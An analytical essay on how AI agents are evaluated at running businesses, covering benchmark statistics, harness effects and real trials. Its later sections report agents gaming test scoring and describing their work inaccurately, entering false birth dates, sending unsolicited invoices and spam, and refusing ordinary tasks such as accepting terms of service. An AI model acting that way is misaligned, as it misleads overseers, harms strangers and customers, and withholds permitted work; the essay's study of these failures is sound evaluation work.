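| Who places the orders | Retailer, no fire | Retailer, fire | Supplier, no fire | Supplier, fire | Orders for nothing, no fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through program | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 0% |
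| Base-stock program | 5.8 | 7.1 | 40.9 | 119.8 | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 24.7 | 130.4 | 178.9 | 47% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 8.0 | 52.4 | 110.1 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 85.4 | 60% |

Much of the variation came from ordering in batches. One Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, although the game has no fixed charge per order that would make large orders cheaper. Every model still filled at least 94% of customers' orders in every game, but the companies' combined score fell below the programs' in five of the six combinations of model and condition.

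The agents could also write on a public message board. The rules forbade side payments, and Amar's keyword search found no agent proposing one, though it could have missed proposals worded differently. The software blocked 9 of the models' 864 orders for breaking a rule, nearly all because the company couldn't pay. But the instructions told agents that the game records violations, so these results may not hold for agents that think nobody is checking.

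### When a model gives no answer

In the first round of games, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and 8 of Luna's failed. Amar's software treated each failure as an order of zero and logged it as a rule violation, so technical faults looked like erratic ordering and misconduct.

One failed call can have a large effect. Suppose a retailer orders 12 units in every period, so its orders have no variance. A call then fails, the software records an order of 0, and the retailer orders 24 the next time to catch up. Over 12 periods, the variance of its orders is now 24. If customer demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 9 to 15, its variance is 4. The retailer's ratio of order variance to demand variance has therefore risen from 0 to 6, about the same as the base-stock program's.

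Luna's calls failed because Amar had exceeded the provider's limit of 20 requests a minute. DeepSeek's answers were longer than the 4,000 tokens that Amar allowed. Amar slowed the requests, raised the token limit to 12,000 and ran both models again. Luna then had one failed call and DeepSeek had seven. In each of those seven, DeepSeek used all 12,000 tokens for hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer.

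The rate limit was a fault in the setup, but a model that reasons until its budget runs out would also leave a real business without an order. Deleting all failed calls would therefore make DeepSeek look more dependable than it is. Amar now records failed calls separately, with their causes.

### The same seed, played twice

A bigger problem in the reruns was that the results of Luna's games with the fire were very different between the two rounds, even though the seeds, instructions and settings were identical and none of Luna's calls failed in either round.

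| Seed | Retailer's ratio, first and second run | Factory's ratio | Supplier's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0, 13.6 | 88.6, 132.6 | 8.0, 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.3, 8.5 | 6.9, 113.4 | 6.6, 94.2 |
| 3 | 14.2, 14.3 | 83.1, 52.2 | 94.2, 28.0 |

On seed 1, the supplier's ratio was 17 times as high in the second run. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical swing in orders was about four times as large.

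The retailer's results depended mostly on the seed, with seed 2 lowest and seed 3 highest both times. At the factory, two runs on one seed could differ as much as runs on different seeds. In the second round, the fire seemed to raise the factory's average ratio from 17.1 to 99.4. In the first round it made almost no difference (63.6 without the fire, 59.5 with it), although failed calls had affected some of the games without the fire. In both rounds, however, each model amplified demand more than the pass-through program did, and DeepSeek also amplified it more than the base-stock program did.

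The seed fixes customer demand, but the model's output is still partly random. If the retailer orders 18 units in one run and 12 in another, the distributor has less stock left in the first run and may reorder sooner, which changes the order the factory receives. Within a few periods, every company faces a different situation in the two runs. Always choosing the most probable token would reduce this variation, but hosted models can still give different answers to the same request.

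If an evaluator uses S seeds and runs the agent R times on each, the uncertainty in the average score is

variance of the average = W / S + A / (S × R),

where W is the variance between simulated worlds and A is the variance between runs in the same world. More runs on one seed reduce only the second term. CEO-Bench ran every model three times on seed 42, so its results could be peculiar to that market however often Chen and colleagues repeat them. With a budget of 15 runs, 15 seeds give a more precise average than five runs on each of three seeds, but the evaluator then can't tell W from A. A few repeated seeds solve that. Giving two agents the same seeds also makes their comparison more precise, as long as a market that is hard for one is hard for the other.

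### Is Claude Opus 5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7?

The September leaderboard for Vending-Bench 2 averages five runs per model. Claude Opus 5 is second with $11,182 ± $2,094, $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, which is third with $10,937 ± $1,181.

Andon Labs does not say whether its margins are standard deviations or standard errors. A standard deviation describes how much single runs differ from one another. A standard error describes how far the average is likely to be from the average of a very large number of runs. For five runs, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √5 (about 2.24). The standard error of the difference between two models' averages is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

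| Comparison | Lead | Standard error of the lead if the margins are standard errors | If the margins are standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 over Opus 4.7 | $245 | $2,404 | $1,075 |
| GPT-6 Astra over Opus 5 | $4,333 | $2,353 | $1,052 |

A lead usually needs to be at least twice its standard error to count as established, and somewhat more with only five runs. Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.7 is far smaller than that on either reading, so the leaderboard doesn't show which model is better.

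The conclusion about GPT-6 Astra depends on whether the margins are standard deviations or standard errors. Two equally good models would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred if the margins are standard deviations, but about one time in nine if they are standard errors. In the second case, Astra would still probably be the better model, but five runs would not have established it.

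Standard errors seem more likely, because Andon Labs says the error bars on its leaderboard for a different test, *Blueprint-Bench 2*, are standard errors. The number of runs is also slightly uncertain. In a September post, Andon Labs gives the same averages for Astra and Opus 5 but says they come from six runs. Six runs would change the standard deviation column by less than a tenth.

### What the best run hides

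The main results chart in CEO-Bench shows only each model's best run. GPT-5.6 Sol, at $11.3 million, is a close second to Claude Fable 5 on that chart, but its other two runs ended in bankruptcy. All three runs used the same seed, so the difference in results came from the agent's own decisions.

The table compares four ways to summarize three runs. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and a bankruptcy counts as zero. Some averages are ranges because the published results table lists final cash only for the best run.

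| Model | Best run | Average | Worst run | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 12.6 | 4.2 to 8.4 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 | 3.8 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 to 1.6 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 or less | 0 of 3 |

Fable 5's best run beat Sol's by 12%, but its average could be more than twice Sol's. Qwen ranks first by worst run or bankruptcy rate. An investor who backed a hundred such companies would care most about the average and would choose Sol over Qwen. The owner of a single company might prefer Qwen, but Qwen lost more than 60% of its starting $1 million in every run.

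Selecting the best run also rewards inconsistency. Suppose one agent averages $6 million with a standard deviation of $1 million, and another averages $5 million with a standard deviation of $4 million. If their results are normally distributed, the best of three runs will average about $6.8 million for the first agent and $8.4 million for the second. The agent with the lower average will therefore usually look better.

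The worst run is a flawed measure because it tends to get worse the more times an evaluator runs the agent. Bankruptcy rates based on three runs are also very rough. An agent with a 50% chance of going bankrupt in each run has a one-in-eight chance of surviving all three (its pass^3).

Chen and colleagues publish the full history of every run, so readers can check for themselves. These histories also show how much a score depends on the date the test stops. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through a run, but its best completed run ended with $33,000.

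### The same model in another harness

Chen and colleagues also ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the coding harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI offer for their own models. Both agents took far fewer turns per simulated day and finished with less money than in the plain harness built for the benchmark. Chen and colleagues suspect that the coding harnesses' standing instructions, which are about software engineering, caused this, but they couldn't inspect the full implementations.

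The drop in turns is more convincing than the lower balance in Codex. Sol's results in the plain harness ranged from bankruptcy to $11.3 million, so confirming a lower balance would take many runs.

The score in Claude Code measures how well a commercial product does a job it wasn't designed for. The score in the plain harness measures how well the model works with a few basic tools and a memory file, the only history it keeps from one simulated week to the next. These conditions are the same for all models, but they favor those that write good notes. Chen and colleagues also adapted their harness to the test, after finding in early runs that two open-source harnesses didn't manage the context window reliably enough for 500 days.

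A harness from the model's developer can also raise a score. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness and 99.9% in one from OpenAI. OpenAI's harness kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories, so the model could reuse earlier work. It cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

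Despite both results, harness comparisons can still help a buyer choose a model. If several models rank in the same order across several harnesses, the ranking probably reflects the models. If the ranking changes, the buyer needs the score for the exact model and harness they plan to use.

### What another run costs

Halving a standard error takes four times as many runs. For a lead of size d to equal two standard errors, an evaluator needs about

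4 × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

runs of each model, where s₁ and s₂ are the models' standard deviations. To confirm Opus 5's $245 lead over Opus 4.7, that means about 385 runs of each if the published margins are standard deviations, and about 1,900 if they are standard errors. At the $476 that a simulated year costs with Opus 5.5, even 385 runs would come to $183,000 per model. It would make more sense to report a tie.

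These prices may be higher than users would pay with caching, a discount that many providers give for text the model has recently processed. Andon Labs calculates the prices without it. A low price can also mislead if the run ended early. Grok 4.20's longest CEO-Bench run cost $3.64, compared with $265 for Fable 5's best, but Grok's company was bankrupt by day 59.

Cost is a weaker reason to keep tests small. Amar's whole pilot used three seeds and cost less than $1, so running 300 seeds with the same models would have cost less than $100.

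### Shortcuts that exploit the simulator

A high score can be accurate and repeatable and still come from a flaw in the test, which more runs would not reveal. In E-Commerce Bench, for example, an agent could avoid every fraudulent supplier by noticing that the honest suppliers in each category have the lower identification numbers.

Recent models take advantage of flaws like this. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with known weaknesses in its scoring. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test measured and tailored its solution to the test data.

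Automatic graders and human readers can both misjudge such cases. In another set of tests, a grader marked about 10% of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. peralice read some of them and at first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's explanations sounded honest. But the explanations gave slightly different numbers from the ones in the model's code. Anyone checking for shortcuts therefore has to look at what the agent did as well as how it described it.

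Publishing a simulator's rules creates another shortcut. According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 remembered from the Vending-Bench paper that each product has a price elasticity. An agent that knows this can estimate the elasticity from sales at two prices on otherwise similar days, without first having to discover how customers behave. Fable 5.2 still placed only twelfth, but a better trader might benefit more from knowing the rule.

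Business Arena's scripted tests of neglect and misuse catch only shortcuts that its designers thought of. To test a newly suspected shortcut, an evaluator can remove it and run the agent again on the same seeds. In E-Commerce Bench, the evaluator would shuffle the suppliers' identification numbers. If the score then falls by more than it normally varies between reruns, the agent was probably using the numbers.

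### What evaluators should report

- The number of failed calls, with their causes, separately from the agent's decisions. Otherwise a rate limit can look like a taste for ordering nothing, as it did in MANGO Arena.
- Results from several seeds, with repeated runs on some of them. Without the reruns, Luna's response to the fire would have looked like a finding.
- Runs that the evaluator has replaced. Amar keeps them along with a log of the experiment, which is how readers can see that the first round pointed to a different conclusion.
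- What the ± means and how many runs it covers, since Astra's lead over Opus 5 is established on one reading and not on the other.
- The final result of every run, alongside the average and the bankruptcy rate. A chart of best runs makes GPT-5.6 Sol look almost as dependable as Fable 5.
- The harness and its version, because Fable 5 and Sol both did worse when only the harness changed. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as running in Codex, with a pass rate of 28.0% on 30 tasks, a likely range of 13.3% to 42.0% and an average cost of $375.70 per run.
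- The smallest difference the test can detect, worked out from a pilot before the main runs. This would warn readers not to rank two models that are $245 apart.
- Full logs, including the agent's code, so that others can find shortcuts the agent's own explanation leaves out. Evaluators can also change the hidden demand figures between releases, so that remembering the paper is less useful.

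## Do simulated results carry over to real businesses?

In Vending-Bench 2's simulated year, Claude Fable 5.2 turns $500 into an average of $9,628. At the end of November 2026, Andon Labs gave the same model real money to start five businesses in a trial called *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench). All five lost money, as did five run by GPT-6.2 Astra and five run by Gemini 4 Neon.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

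In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business started with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and an email address. The agents chose what to sell, but it had to be something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. They had to deliver it within 24 hours and make refunds easy, and they could not contact strangers to sell to them. The rules allowed no human help, but Faisal reports that some agents passed tasks to a human.

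In the table, spending is revenue plus losses.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average spending per business | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 | $18, $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $342 | $203 | $95, $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $282 | $256 | $130, $311 |

These losses leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs didn't publish.

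Fable earned most of its revenue from energy-code reports for builders ($316) and same-day funeral programs ($338). The funeral business had the highest revenue and the largest loss of all 15 businesses. It must have spent about $840 in just over three days to make two sales.

All 12 sales came through Google Ads. Of the people who clicked on Fable's ads, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, nearly as much as the $1,711 Fable spent, though the extra orders would also have cost something to fill. This somewhat supports Andon Labs' conclusion that the models are getting close to running a profitable business. But a three-day-old website might not reach 4% even if a person ran it.

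Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, asked for human help 21 times, and turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour rule too strictly. Neon needed less help, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't have. Fable refused to give a false birth date.

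### Why doing nothing wins a three-day test

An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15 businesses. Andon Labs says Astra won by calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. That conclusion was correct under these rules, although 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) says Astra reached it more out of pessimism than from data.

As in CEO-Bench's 50-day test, the agents had little time to earn back what a new business spends at the start. In an invented example, trying out an idea costs $200 and has a one-in-five chance of leading to a business that makes $20 a day. The expected profit after T days is

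0.2 × $20 × T − $200.

This comes to −$188 after three days, zero after 50 days and $1,260 after a year. A test that stops on day 3 will usually rank an agent that tries the idea below one that does nothing, even though trying it is the better decision for a business that plans to operate for more than 50 days.

Counting only cash adds to the problem, because a working website or an advertisement that has begun to attract buyers adds nothing to the final score. A daily fee like the one in Vending-Bench 2 wouldn't have changed the ranking, since every business would have paid the same amount. An idle agent loses in Vending-Bench 2 because a well-run machine has time to earn far more than its costs.

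Ranking the models by revenue would put Fable first, but it would also reward an agent for spending $840 to make $338.

### Invoices for work nobody ordered

Bottleneck Labs ran two earlier trials in 2026 with fewer rules. In the first, described in *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol was given an existing iPhone app, $350 and 24 hours. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing. The agent spent $99.50 on 50 paid testers, in a campaign that gave them an incentive to buy the app, in effect paying people to become customers. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free.

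The setup caused some of the problems. The service that issued the agent's payment card was broken, and bot defenses kept the agent from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt. The agent also lost three hours, an eighth of the run, to a crash after its browser used up the computer's memory.

In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they spent about $360 of their capital and $2,800 in model fees. Their only revenue was $5 that the Grok 4.5 agent had paid itself.

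The Qwen 3.8 agent offered to audit software projects. When email providers blocked its mass mailings, it switched to the payment company Stripe, which emails invoices to customers itself, and sent 50 invoices totaling $12,350 to people who had ordered nothing. It considered whether this was too aggressive but concluded that sending them was "a legitimate sales action". The Grok agent sent another $81 in invoices, bringing the total to $12,431. It also collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from the forum Hacker News and sent them advertisements, about three a day according to one recipient. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and canceled the invoices.

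Unlike Claude Opus 5 in Vending-Bench Arena, the Qwen and Grok agents dealt with real people, some of whom wrote back asking them to stop. Both agents ran on different models from the ones in the Arena, so their behavior doesn't show that Opus 5 would behave as badly outside it.

The trial provides almost no basis for comparing models. Each model had one run and chose its own business, and the staff cut two runs short. The seven businesses had 11 genuine visitors in total, too few to show whether anyone wanted what they sold. The trial also had no human comparison, so it is unclear how much a competent person would have made with the same $300 and 72 hours. MMM-Bench improved on the trial's design by giving each model five businesses and banning unsolicited messages, but it had no human comparison either.

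### Project Vend

The longest-running real trial began in early 2025, with an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the trial as the next step after Vending-Bench, meant to see how the simulated research carried over to the physical world. Employees made requests on Slack. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler.

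The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. Its largest loss came from selling tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. Employees talked it into discount codes and free goods. When one employee pointed out that a 25% employee discount made little sense if 99% of its customers were employees, the agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, then started offering them again within days. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It spent part of March 31 and April 1 claiming to be a person who would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

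Vending-Bench could not have revealed most of these weaknesses because it simulates customers with equations and gives them no way to ask for a discount. The real shop was also an incomplete test, because Andon Labs was the wholesaler and the agent never had to deal with a dishonest supplier.

By August 2025, seven machines at AI companies and related firms had made over $14,000 in total sales. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) states that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. Customers usually tried to trick each agent several times a day. One agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Another customer copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. That sale didn't go through because a person had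 to approve every purchase. This approval step means that the machines' finances also reflect some human judgment.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a much better business. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and the agent had opened machines in New York and London. It now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, and could see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. One of the most effective changes was making it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Its quotes became higher and its promised waits longer, but both were more realistic.

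Anthropic also put a second agent, called the CEO, in charge of the first. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the business started to make money despite the CEO. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots.

Newer models probably account for some of the improvement, but nobody can say how much, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same few months, and its employees were getting tired of pushing for discounts. The agents still needed a lot of human help, including with getting out of awkward deals with customers. They did badly again when they faced people who had not dealt with them before. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* found several ways to get free goods, and OECD's *AI-Run Vending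 Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) reports losses of more than $1,000 from machines in offices and newsrooms.

Andon Labs has since become much more positive. By the end of 2025, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by the company. In June 2026, co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better with the office machine. Petersson was judging his own project, and a trial with a human shopkeeper would be better evidence.

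### A shop and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs moved on to businesses with rent and employees. An agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, with a reported $100,000 and a three-year lease, according to Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites a September account by a local news site, which found no customers and a business losing money fast.

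The other agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. It started with a budget of $21,000, and by mid-May it had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, according to Associated Press reporting cited in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). That same week, the payments news site PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

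*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost as much as the café's revenue or more. The café had taken in about $200 a day in its first month. Ten sales would have to average $20 each to match that, so business has very likely fallen since the opening. Revenue now barely covers the model's fees, before rent, wages or coffee beans, so one-time setup costs can't explain most of the losses, as Andon Labs could still hope they did in May.

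Both agents have made mistakes like those of simulated shopkeepers, which lose track of what they have ordered and decided, so on this point the simulated results carried over. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs thinks that earlier orders had dropped out of Mona's context window. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that Luna had forgotten a policy it had written.

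### What each kind of test can do

| | Simulated business | Real business |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator can vary | Any single condition, such as a tariff or a supplier's closure | The model, tools, budget and rules, while the market changes on its own |
| What the evaluator can repeat | The same year on the same seed, as often as the budget allows | Only the general setup, never the same week with the same customers |
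| What can surprise the agent | Events and behavior that the designers included | Anything, including a broken payment card or an impostor on Slack |
| Who can come to harm | Nobody in the simulated market | Customers, employees and strangers |

The possibility of harm also limits what a real trial can measure. Bottleneck Labs had to stop its two most aggressive agents, and Andon Labs keeps a person in charge of purchases at its vending machines. A responsible evaluator will therefore never see the worst that an agent would have done in a real business, whereas a simulation can let the agent continue until it goes bankrupt.

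Real trials can have some of the experimental control of a simulation. Project Deal, for example, ran several copies of the same market and assigned models at random in some of them. This is much harder to do with a café.

Real trials can also make simulations more realistic, as they did with Vending-Bench 2, but designers can only add problems that someone has already encountered.

### Do the model rankings agree?

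Simulated and real-business results can't yet be compared properly. Of the three MMM-Bench models, only Fable 5.2 has a Vending-Bench 2 score in the published figures above. If the closest relatives of the other two stand in for them, the simulated order is Gemini 4 Carbon, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2. The MMM-Bench order is Astra, Fable, Gemini by profit and Fable, Gemini, Astra by sales. By either measure, only one of the three pairs of models comes out in the same order as in the simulation. With only three models, even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six.

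The MMM-Bench ranking is itself uncertain. Astra's businesses lost $113 less than Fable's on average, but the standard error is about $88, and one funeral business accounts for half of Fable's total loss. Astra's $167 lead over Neon is probably real, since it is about three times its standard error. There is also some evidence that Fable is better than Astra at finding buyers, as four of its five businesses sold something and none of Astra's did. If the two models were equally likely to make a sale, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about one time in twenty.

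Running more businesses would reduce the effect of chance. If losses kept varying as much as they did, about 12 businesses per model would be enough to confirm a $113 gap between Astra and Fable. But that would only show which model loses less in three days, and Astra lost less mostly by spending little. All 15 businesses also opened in the same week before Christmas, and several sold holiday products, so the models might rank differently in March.

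### Easy simulations or short trials?

Many simulations are hard, so the gap may not be fully explained by simulations being too easy. More than half of the runs in CEO-Bench ended in bankruptcy, and no AI agent in RetailBench made a profit. Simulations do leave out some real difficulties, however. A simulated vending machine stands where people already buy snacks, its customers never haggle, and the agent never has to prove to a website that it is human.

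The other explanation is that the real trials were too short and tested a different skill. An agent with a vending machine runs a known business, while the agents in MMM-Bench had to invent a product and find strangers willing to buy it within 77 hours. The results fit this explanation fairly well. Agents running a known business with customers close by have made money in simulation and, since late 2025, in real offices. When agents had to win customers for a new company, most failed in CEO-Bench, and none of the 22 new businesses in MMM-Bench and the seven-model trial made a profit. CEO-Bench fits the explanation only loosely, because it gives its agents 500 days and a ready-made product.

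The café is the best evidence that a simulated vending machine makes agents look better at running a business than they are, because it sells an ordinary product and is still losing money after seven months. But it also pays rent and wages that a vending machine doesn't, and plenty of cafés with human managers fail in their first year. Someone would have to run a similar café on the same budget to show how much of the loss is Mona's fault.
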